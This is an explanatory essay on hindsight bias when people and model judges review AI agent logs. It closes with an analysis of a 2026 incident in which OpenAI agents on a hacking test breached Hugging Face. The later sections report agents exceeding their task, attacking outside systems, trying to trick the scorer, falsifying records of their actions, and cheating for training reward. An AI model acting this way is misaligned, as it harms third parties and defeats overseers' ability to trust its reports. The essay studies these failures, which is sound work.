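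Asking reviewers to rate quality of care instead of preventability does not make them agree. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues say that almost all earlier studies found reliabilities of around 0.2 to 0.3 for both kinds of rating. In Hofer's study, the reliability of quality ratings across pairs of reviewers was 0.14 before discussion and 0.17 afterwards, well below the figures for ratings of whether care had caused the problem. A hospital would still need many reviews of a case to judge it reliably.

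The proposal has two unstated advantages. First, reviewers can rate the care without knowing the outcome, which they would need to know to judge whether different care would have changed it. Second, a shared bias matters less if every patient in the comparison died. If knowing about the death lowers every rating by 20 points, for example, the difference between two hospitals stays the same. The comparison would still be unfair if the deaths at one hospital were more surprising and therefore lowered its ratings more.

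Manaseki-Holland and colleagues accept the main objection to rating care, which is that health systems want to know how many deaths poor care causes and ratings cannot provide that number. Two hospitals could have equally poor ratings even though the lapses at one were mostly harmless and those at the other killed patients. A health service with limited money would want to know which hospital was which. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues would reply that reviewers' estimates of preventability cannot provide the number either, because nobody has shown that the estimates match real probabilities.

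A hospital could also miss chances to prevent future harm. Reviewers might rightly say that the man with dull abdominal pain received good care and stop there, without asking whether a phone call the next morning could have brought him back before his appendix ruptured. The hospital could test this by calling future patients and counting how many still return with a rupture.

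## Do reviewers of AI agents agree, and do outcomes sway them?

Developers review AI agents' logs for much the same reason that hospitals review deaths. A reviewer decides whether the agent completed its task and, if not, where it went wrong. Researchers then treat these verdicts as the correct answers when they compare agents or test software that looks for agents' mistakes. If another reviewer would have given different verdicts, those answers are partly arbitrary.

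Medical reviewers tend to agree more on whether a patient was harmed than on whether the harm was preventable. For an agent, the matching questions are whether the task failed and which of the agent's actions, if any, was to blame.

### Whether a run failed, and why

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had at least two people independently judge each of 106 runs by a web-browsing agent. The annotators first practised on ten runs with known answers. They then judged whether a reasonable user would consider the task done (the outcome) and whether the agent had worked well (the process). For example, an agent that finds the right product but cannot buy it because the site demands a password should pass on process and fail on outcome. The annotators disagreed about the outcome of 22 runs and the process of 29.

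Two other studies allow a similar comparison. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two annotators read 185 logs of agents that operate a computer through its screen and sorted the control failures they found, such as repeating the same actions in a loop, into seven types. *ATBench* (2026) had three graduate students classify 50 unsafe runs by the harm that could result and by how the agent had failed, then compared their answers with the benchmark's final labels.

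| Study | Broader question | Agreement | Narrower question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues | Was the task done? | kappa 0.57 | Did the agent work well? | kappa 0.45 |
| *LocalLSTC* | Was there any control failure? | kappa 0.75 | Which type? | kappa 0.66 on average |
| *ATBench* | What kind of harm? | 84.7% | How did the agent fail? | 67.3% |

All three comparisons show differences in the same direction as the medical studies, but they are small, and the gap of seven runs in the first could easily be chance. In *LocalLSTC*, the annotators agreed most about loops (kappa 0.79), which anyone can see in the log, just as physicians agree most about wound infections.

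High percentage agreement on whether an agent succeeded can be misleading, as percentage agreement can be in medicine. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled 1,302 runs by web agents and settled disagreements by discussion. A second person labelled a subset of the runs, and the two sets of labels matched on success 89.3 percent of the time. Kappa would be about 0.75 if both annotators called 30 percent of those runs successful, but about 0.41 if they called only 10 percent successful.

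Rosset and colleagues later rechecked 30 runs that these experts had labelled successful, and thought eight had failed. In one of those eight, the user wanted the item shown in a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose an item shown in a phone screenshot. The recheck followed stricter guidelines, so part of the difference comes from how success was defined.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Agreement on the responsible step is sometimes high. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators to find the earliest mistake responsible for each failure. Kappa was 0.91 for runs in which agents used tools and talked to users, and 0.67 for coding runs, which were about four times as long. For *CodeTracer* (2026), two people independently labelled 15 percent of a set of coding runs, with a kappa of 0.73. These figures are higher than Rosset's kappa for whether the task was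 done, so the pattern from medicine does not hold across studies.

But a kappa for choosing a step is not comparable with a kappa for a yes-or-no question. When a run has 120 steps, two people will rarely pick the same one by chance, so kappa is nearly the same as percentage agreement. A kappa of 0.67 then means that two annotators agree about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 83 percent for the same kappa on a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers.

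The figure of 0.67 also leaves out the hardest cases. According to the appendix, Qi and colleagues dropped 24 of 110 coding runs because no two annotators had chosen the same step. Counting those runs as complete disagreement would reduce the figure to about 0.52. (The main text says that 91.9 percent of the coding runs had a usable label, which does not fit 86 out of 110.)

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test in which a software engineer and a language model each looked for the first mistake in the same 30 failed coding runs. Their answers matched in 15, which is consistent with a figure near one-half.

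One reason for the disagreement is that a failed run usually contains many mistakes. Qi and colleagues sampled 50 failed runs and found 381 errors, or nearly eight per run. They attributed each failure to one error, and the agents had later repaired 62 percent of the others. A reviewer has to find the errors and then work out which ones still mattered at the end.

### Different definitions of the mistake

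Researchers define the step responsible for an agent's failure in different ways, much as medical researchers have done with "preventable" harm. If an agent misreads a file at step 5, writes a faulty repair at step 20 and sees a test fail at step 30, which step is responsible can depend on the definition.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They would probably choose step 5. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators mark the first step where the failure becomes visible, which could be step 30. (The same study reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.88 for whether the agent completed its task, but these do not tell us how far annotators agreed about the step.)

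Zhang's definition also assumes that every action after the corrected one is right, which is like asking whether a patient would have lived with optimal care. An agent that misreads a file might usually notice within a few steps and recover, but if it failed to do so in one run, the misreading would count as decisive. A developer then learns what could have saved that run, but not how much the mistake reduced the agent's chances of success.

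Zhang and colleagues divided 184 failure logs among three experts, so at first only one person judged each log. The experts marked 15 to 30 percent of their own answers as uncertain and discussed these until they all agreed. They then checked one another's remaining answers and discussed any discrepancies. The work took about 84 hours. The discussions and checks probably removed some oversights, but they can't show how often three experts working separately would have chosen the same step. As with the Dutch pairs of physicians, another group might have reached a different consensus.

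This limits what a test against such labels can measure. If careful people choose the same step only half the time, a language model that judged as well as a person would score about 50 percent. The best methods that Zhang and colleagues tried found the right step in only 14.2 percent of cases, so disagreement between people cannot fully explain the low scores.

The models did better at naming which of several cooperating agents was responsible, with the best method correct in 53.5 percent of cases. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a wider gap between naming the agent and naming the step on the harder logs in this collection, which involve an average of 5.7 agents. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, named the right agent in 59.8 percent of these logs but the right step in only 6.9 percent. It usually blamed the right agent for the wrong action, so someone who saw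 only the first figure could overestimate how well it understood the failures.

### Looking backwards from a known failure

Annotators who label only failed runs know the outcome before they start. In *CodeTracer*, annotators had the correct solution and worked backwards from the failing test, asking at each point what earlier decision had led to the problem.

Working backwards from the test is a sensible way to find something to fix, but it is also like solving Fischhoff's maze from the exit. An annotator who follows one chain of causes back to step 5 may not notice how many other readings of the file looked plausible at the time. Two annotators who work backwards from the same test are also likely to follow the same chain, which could raise their agreement without making them better judges of whether the agent acted reasonably.

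Shen and colleagues hid the outcomes from their human annotator, who read the 30 failed runs mixed with ten successful ones and found no mistake in seven of the failures. An annotator who knew that those seven runs had failed, and who had to fill in which step was responsible, would have been under pressure to name one. The annotator may have missed mistakes in some of the seven, but in others the agent may have taken the equivalent of reasonable care and still failed.

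### What happens when a model judge sees more

Reading logs is slow, so developers increasingly use model judges, language models that grade what another AI system did. Researchers can test whether a piece of information changes a model judge's grade by showing it the same log with and without that information. This is harder to do with a person, who would remember the first reading.

In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested for something like hindsight bias, using 499 attempts by coding agents to find the files relevant to a reported problem. They kept the judge and the scoring instructions the same and changed only whether the judge could see what happened after a step. When the judge could see later steps, it shifted blame towards them.

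Later steps depend on earlier ones, so a judge who sees them is no longer assessing an action only by what came before it. Some of the shift in blame could still be reasonable, because a later error message may show that an earlier command did not do what the agent thought. He and colleagues also tried to measure each action's real effect by running the agents again, but the effects were too weak to locate at a feasible cost. The extra information therefore changed how judges assigned blame, but we don't know which assignment was more accurate.

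Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, tested the effect of disclosing a result. In 1,255 runs, agents were asked to write a test that would expose a known software bug. They submitted nothing in 115 of those runs. A useful test fails while the bug is present and passes once the bug is fixed. The agents could see whether their test failed on the faulty software, but they never saw the fix. Only 208 runs produced a useful test by the researchers' strictest definition.

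A model judge rated the quality of the agent's work from the log. In one condition, the researchers also gave it the first half of the result: whether the finished test had run and failed on the faulty software. They measured how often the judge scored a randomly chosen run that produced a useful test higher than one that didn't. Without the added information, it did so about 73 percent of the time. Including it raised that rate by 10 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 6 to 15), and by 7 points for a smaller judge that reasoned before scoring. Showing the main judge the correct fix instead made no clear difference.

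The disclosed result was true and informative, so not all of this is outcome bias. All 208 useful tests were among the 722 that ran and failed. Someone who knew only this result could rank a useful run above a useless one about 75 percent of the time, counting ties as half. That is slightly better than the judge did by reading the log, so a judge predicting usefulness should use the result.

But the judge's task was to rate the work, not to predict anything, and the ratings changed even though the agent's actions were identical in both conditions. A developer who already knows the result and treats such a rating as separate evidence of how well the agent worked would be counting the result twice, just as a medical reviewer can count a patient's harm twice.

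To separate outcome bias from reasonable learning, researchers would need a design closer to Caplan's. They could attach a good result to one copy of a complete log and a bad result to another, state the odds of each result in both, and compare the ratings. Other experiments show that irrelevant details can change a model judge's verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two answers changed the weakest model's verdict in 32 percent of cases and the strongest models' verdicts in 12 to 15 percent. Strong model judges might likewise be less susceptible to outcome bias but still show some.

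The opposite problem is a bad action that leaves the final answer unchanged. *trajectory-judge* (2026) points out that researchers need to check whether such a fault appears in what the judge receives. A judge that sees only the agent's final reply cannot notice the fault.

### Judges that make the same mistake

A developer can easily ask ten model judges instead of one, which would be hard to arrange with physicians. But extra judges help only as far as their errors are independent. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two judges, then

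equivalent number of independent judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, nine judges provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges provides more than two would. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimated this correlation for juries whose members were all the same model and found that their votes were not independent. The strength of the correlation mattered more than the number of judges.

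Shen and colleagues compared four OpenAI models as judges by asking them to find the first mistake in each of 47 failed and ten successful coding runs. They had each model answer three times for 20 of the runs.

| Judge | Found a mistake in failed runs | Found a mistake in successful runs | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 15 of 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |
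| GPT-5.5 | 36 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 20 |
| o3 | 34 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 20 |

The two GPT-6 judges gave the same answer for 52 of the 57 runs, but much of this agreement was on steps that made no difference. The researchers restarted the agent just before and just after each of the 46 steps that GPT-6.1 Sol had marked, and at 30 of them the agent's chance of success did not fall. Since the two judges differed on only five runs, they must have shared at least 25 of those 30 answers. The next most similar pair, GPT-5.5 and o3, matched on 21 runs, and three judges from different generations all matched on only three.

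The most consistent judges also reported mistakes most often. GPT-6.1 Sol reported a mistake in 98 percent of the failed runs and 80 percent of the successful ones, so its report of a mistake multiplies the odds that a run failed by only about 1.2. For o3, which often contradicted itself, the figure is about 2.4. Both figures are rough because there were only ten successful runs, but they show why a developer should not choose a judge for its consistency alone. A mistake reported in a successful run may also be real, since an agent can err and recover. Even in a failed run, a judge's report of a mistake cannot show that the mistake explains the failure.

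The software engineer and the model that labelled runs from blind pages (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5) were more selective. Together they reported a mistake in 42 of 60 readings of failed runs and in one of 20 readings of successful runs. Claude was a different model, from a different developer, and it also had different instructions, so we cannot tell whether the model or the instructions made it more selective.

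Using judges from different developers may reduce shared errors, but it can also show how uncertain the labels are. For *BenchTrace* (2026), models from Anthropic and Google marked where agents had failed in six kinds of task. Their overlap ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, where 1 means they found all the same failures. Their agreement on the type of failure, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.23 to 0.64. These figures may overstate the models' agreement, because both had seen the same draft annotation and the comparison covered only failures that both considered central. Human experts then resolved the models' disagreements.

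### People who see a judge's verdict

Developers often have a person check a model judge's work. In the second stage of their study, after the annotators had given their own verdicts and reasons, Rosset and colleagues showed them a model judge's. The annotators changed 16.6 percent of their judgments about the outcome, nearly always from success to failure. Agreement between the annotators and the model, measured by kappa, rose from 0.39 to 0.63.

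Some of the changes were clearly improvements. One annotator had credited an agent with finding a weekly house-cleaning service because it had selected a "weekly" filter on one website. The model's output showed that the agent's recommended provider came from elsewhere, where nothing confirmed weekly visits. But every annotator saw the judge's actual verdict, and no group was shown a wrong one for comparison. So, as with the nurses who followed a physician's stated diagnosis, we cannot tell how often the annotators learned something and how often they deferred.

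The annotators disagreed with one another about 22 outcomes before seeing the model's verdict and 18 afterwards, yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell slightly from 0.57 to 0.53. The figures imply that the share of runs they called successful dropped from about 41 to 24 percent, and when more of the answers are "failure", more of them match by chance. A developer who measured only agreement with the model's verdict would see a large improvement, even though the annotators agreed with one another hardly more than before.

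None of this shows whether knowing an agent's result sways the people who review its log. The experiments on physicians, students and judges suggest that it would, but applying them to agents is an inference. An agent's log usually records its actions more completely than a medical record does, so a reviewer should learn less from the result about what the agent did, and a large change in the rating after learning the result would be harder to justify. Reviewers may also hold a machine to a different standard from a person, and experiments in which a doctor made every decision cannot show whether they do.

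### One classification and three published figures

A disputed label can change a headline figure far more than you would expect from the number of disagreements. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It calls this the model's time horizon. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest.

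The estimate is so sensitive because it depends on where the success rate crosses 50 percent. Suppose a model completes 45 of 100 runs as intended on the longest tasks in the test and passes another ten by exploiting a flaw in the automatic check. If those ten count as failures, its success rate is 45 percent and its time horizon is shorter than those tasks. If they count as successes, the rate is 55 percent and the horizon is longer than any task in the test, so the researchers have to extrapolate it.

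Reviewers would also have to agree on which runs involved cheating. If two of them disagreed about six of the ten, they would agree on 94 percent of all runs, but one could put the success rate at 45 percent and the other at 51, on opposite sides of the line.

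## Judging what an AI agent could have foreseen

Even when reviewers agree on which step caused a failure, the agent may have acted reasonably, just as a competent doctor can send home a patient who turns out to have appendicitis.

Suppose a company tells an agent to free up storage by removing unused data tables. The agent finds a table that no program has read for 90 days. The table has no listed owner and its name ends in "old", so the agent deletes it. Two weeks later, the program that prepares the annual accounts fails without the table, and the company spends $50,000 rebuilding the data. The agent could have asked every team whether anyone needed the table, which would have cost $2,000 in staff time.

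A reviewer could compare the deletion with what a competent person would have done, what a comparable AI system would have done, or what the instructions allowed. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, treats AI systems as objects that cannot bear responsibility. A court would therefore use such a standard to judge a company or a person. A developer may still want to judge the agent itself to decide whether to change it.

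### What a competent person would have done

The most familiar standard is what a competent database administrator would have done with the same information. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes a similar standard for developers, who would have to take as much care as a prudent expert in their field. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers a rule that would hold an agent built for one field to a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same work. It warns that the rule could deter well-resourced developers from building specialised agents and leave the work to companies whose agents are less safe.

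A more basic objection to the human standard is that people and agents are good at different things. An agent might be able to search all the company's code for the table's name in a minute, while a person might need days. A person might remember a colleague in accounts mentioning the table. The standard could therefore excuse an agent for skipping a check that would have taken it very little time, or blame it for not knowing something nobody had told it.

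Hindsight can also affect what the reviewer imagines the administrator doing. The students Fischhoff tested expected people who didn't know an outcome to have seen it coming. A reviewer who knows why the accounts failed may similarly imagine an administrator who would have thought of programs that run once a year.

### What a comparable system would have done

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes treating an AI system as negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined average for people and AI systems doing the same kind of task. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that a court could apply this rule without investigating how the system works.

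Suppose 2 percent of deletions by people and 1 percent of deletions by AI agents cause harm. If people do 90 percent of the deleting, the average rate is 1.9 percent, and an agent with a 1.5 percent rate passes. If agents later do 90 percent of the deleting, the average falls to 1.1 percent and the same agent fails. Diamantis sees this as an advantage because the standard becomes more demanding as AI improves. He also argues that the standard would encourage firms to release only systems that make people safer overall.

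This approach avoids asking how foreseeable a particular harm was. But the reviewer is then judging the system's record, and an agent with an excellent record can still do something reckless. Hindsight can also influence which tasks the reviewer counts as the same kind. If the reviewer compares the agent only with others that deleted tables needed for annual accounts, every one of them will have caused harm.

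Under a simpler version of the standard, reviewers check whether similar agents would have done the same thing. This fails badly if all the similar agents misbehave. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on a shared message board at the time joined the attack. This standard would treat joining as normal and the agent that refused as abnormal.

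### What the instructions allowed

A reviewer could instead ask whether the agent stayed within its instructions. This is often the easiest standard to apply, but instructions can't cover every case. An instruction to delete any table unread for 90 days would allow an agent to delete one named "payroll backup, keep", which no sensible person would do. An agent can also break an instruction harmlessly, for example by opening a file it was not supposed to.

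An instruction can also seem clearer after the harm than it was before. Once the accounts have failed, it seems obvious that "unused" excludes a table that a program reads once a year, but beforehand it was natural to interpret the word as meaning that nothing had read the table for 90 days. A company could test this by showing the instruction and a description of the table to people who don't know what happened, and asking whether the agent was allowed to delete it.

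In the Hugging Face breach, the instructions were clear from the start. Each agent was told to use one specified weakness in a test program and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. Wijk and colleagues mention one complication, that agents later received requests from other agents and may have treated them as instructions.

*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", under which reviewers judge the developer's design rather than the agent's choice. They check whether the developer built in specific safeguards, such as a step that verifies the user's constraints, and can do so without knowing how a task ended. But as with a medical checklist, someone has to decide which safeguards belong on the list, and after an accident the missing one will seem essential.

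### Running the agent again

All these standards depend on the information the agent had, and a complete log contains everything it received before it acted. *Acting with AI* would require companies to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, actions, approvals and system state. A reviewer could then read the log and stop just before the deletion.

The company can also restart the agent from that moment many times, which no hospital can do with a doctor. If the agent asks the teams first in 180 of 200 reruns, deleting the table without asking was an unusual lapse. If it never asks, the company should expect the same thing to happen again.

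Reruns can also estimate how likely the harm was, but an exact copy of the original situation would be misleading. The accounts program needed this table, so deleting it would cause the harm every time, but the agent did not know that. To measure the risk the agent faced, the company needs many tables that would have looked the same to it, including some that programs still use. This is like finding out how many patients with a soft abdomen and normal blood tests turn out to have appendicitis.

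Suppose the company recreates 200 such situations, lets the agent delete the table in each, and finds that four deletions cause a similar loss. The estimated risk is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.8 to 5 percent. By the Hand formula, the agent should have asked if the expected loss was greater than the $2,000 cost of asking:

| Risk of harm | Expected loss | Was it reasonable not to ask? |
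|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (low end of the interval) | $400 | Yes |
| 2% (estimate from reruns) | $1,000 | Yes |
| 5% (high end of the interval) | $2,500 | No |
| 40% (reviewer who knows the outcome) | $20,000 | No |

The reviewer who remembers the risk as 40 percent thinks the agent ignored an expected loss ten times the cost of asking. The reruns show that she is almost certainly wrong about the risk, but they don't settle whether the agent should have asked, because the expected loss equals the cost of asking at a risk of 4 percent, which lies within the interval. If the company did 400 reruns and eight ended in harm, the top of the interval would fall to about 3.9 percent, just low enough to clear the agent.

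The calculation also depends on which check the reviewer has in mind. Perhaps the $2,000 would pay for 100 separate inquiries at $20 each, and only the one to the accounts team would have revealed the problem. The agent may have had no reason to ask that team first, even though after the harm it looks as if it risked $50,000 to save $20. But if the log shows that the agent had already seen the word "accounts" in the table's description, it did have a reason, and skipping the $20 inquiry was careless even at a risk of 2 percent.

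An agent could also look blameless because it read very little. If it never opened the table's description, the company might choose the 200 comparison tables without considering what the description said. The reruns would then measure the risk given what the agent had read, even though a careful agent would have read more. Before using the 2 percent, the reviewer therefore has to decide what the agent should have read.

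### What the developer could have foreseen

A developer sees many more runs than any one agent. Suppose its agents delete 10,000 tables like this one each year. At a risk of 2 percent, about 200 deletions will cause losses, totaling $10 million. Asking the team before each deletion would cost $20 million. But if the developer could back up every deleted table for $1 million, it should do so. Its failure to provide backups was then unreasonable, even though the agent's decision may have been reasonable given that it had no backup system.

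According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a developer's negligence may be difficult to prove because agents can cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. In this example, though, the developer could predict roughly how many deletions would go wrong, but not which ones.

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) argues that agents behave unexpectedly because of choices developers make, as they often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of predictability. Abungu would make it easier for injured people to show that a developer owed them a duty of care, while courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer had breached it. This would stop developers from using their own systems' unpredictability as an excuse, but hindsight bias could still affect how courts judge breach.

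*The AI Criminal Mastermind* also objects to weighing costs against benefits. Developers might argue that even large risks are small compared with the usefulness of agents, but the article considers this too close to saying that the end justifies the means. The objection is strongest when the costs and losses fall on different people. If the deleted table had belonged to a customer, the company would have saved its own $2,000 by risking the customer's $50,000.

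### When reruns and logs mislead

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so the outcome can't influence it the way it can influence a doctor's later account. But the written reasoning may not reflect what drove the action. The agent might write that it deleted the table because nobody had read it for 90 days, when it actually did so because the table's name contained the word "old". The company could test this by changing the name and running the agent again. If the agent now usually keeps the table, the name affected its decision.

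The log may also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts from the Hugging Face breach, agents had deliberately falsified records of some of their actions. The cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

Reruns are informative only if they faithfully reproduce the original conditions. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise computer systems while taking the same hacking test. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. Reviewers who reran the agents in that setting might have concluded that the breach was extremely unlikely, even though the agents had been working under quite different conditions. A faithful rerun would also have to include the messages that about 1,200 agents were sending one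 another.

Sometimes the model is no longer available. After the breach, OpenAI deactivated the internal research model that had powered about 95 percent of the agents involved, and Wijk and colleagues could not use it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Without the original model, investigators could only infer this from the logs. A newer version might behave differently, so rerunning it would give weak evidence about the original.

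### Two accounts of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published its technical report on the breach on 26 August 2026. On the same day, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. METR and Redwood worked together, so there were only two reviews of the event.

Both reviews found that the agents had gone beyond their task, but described their motives differently. OpenAI's report says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers. After reading a paper about the test, however, they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI was not running such a check.

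Wijk and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, so at least 86 had both motives. When limited to one main motive per agent, it assigned the scorer to about 60 percent and solutions or records to roughly 30 percent.

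The investigators say that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts for either purpose. They also had no time to check the classifications carefully. They and OpenAI therefore disagree mainly about which of two common motives mattered more, much as reviewers can disagree about which of several errors caused a failure. OpenAI's report also mentions attempts to hide cheating from the scorer, so the two accounts differ even less.

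The explanation based on the scorer seems more convincing, because agents that could already produce the answers had little reason to steal them. But the 60 percent figure is too uncertain to settle the question.

A court might not need to settle the question of intent, which is generally irrelevant to responsibility for most torts, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). Intent matters more for preventing another breach. If agents are mainly looking for solutions, the developer can make the solutions harder to find. That would do little to stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to fool the scorer.

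The two reviews were not fully independent. OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that the outside assessment would inform its own report. It also supplied the data, commented on drafts and could remove confidential information. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but both they and OpenAI knew how the incident had ended.

They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although the same model powered about 5 percent of the agents. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so they warn that their account may be too charitable.

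The reviewers' understanding changed as their data grew from about 80 selected transcripts to about 1,300, which covered slightly more than 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. They learned only during the final visit that agents had falsified some records. They also discovered that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. A careful reviewer who stopped after the first set of transcripts could have reached a different conclusion.

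Wijk and colleagues had a model search a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found strong evidence that agents often recognised that their actions were outside the task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the test server, not Hugging Face's systems. The sample was small, but the agents wrote these comments before the outcome, so hindsight cannot explain them. Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the agents might not have considered their work cheating, but that now looks less plausible.

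### Warnings that looked clearer afterwards

The breach also raises the question of what OpenAI's staff could have foreseen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI acknowledges that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using an internal system to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. To judge fairly whether this was the serious mistake it now appears to be, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless and what would have been lost by stopping the test.

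By 5 July, the evidence was much stronger because staff had found that agents had gained administrator control of the internal system. OpenAI took it offline, made changes and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents began the attack on Hugging Face within days. Reviewers can see without hindsight that the danger was serious by then, but they could still exaggerate how obvious it was that the changes would fail.

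Different people also knew different things. An internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages in May, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognise the importance of these messages in early July. A report written after the breach lists all the warnings together, but nobody may have seen them that way at the time. A reviewer can still fault the company for not bringing the information together, but that is a different criticism from saying the on-call staff should have predicted the breach.

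### Bad conduct that ends well

Most careless actions do no harm. If the agent deletes the table without asking in all 200 reruns, four end badly. A company that reviews only failures would see those four and might never notice that the agent does not ask.

Rewarding good outcomes during training can also make bad conduct more common. Developers train many agents by rewarding successful results, so an agent that succeeds by cheating receives the same reward as one that does the work. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but found a way to copy it and was rewarded. OpenAI identified this case while investigating the origins of the breach, and its later reviews found that cheating had increased during the training of the models involved.

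Hindsight was useful here because reviewers then knew what to look for in runs that had ended well. Regular sampling might find such conduct sooner. If 1 percent of successful runs involve cheating, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one such run. The reviewer would still have to recognise the cheating, and OpenAI notes that it can be hard to distinguish from the shortcuts developers often want agents to find.
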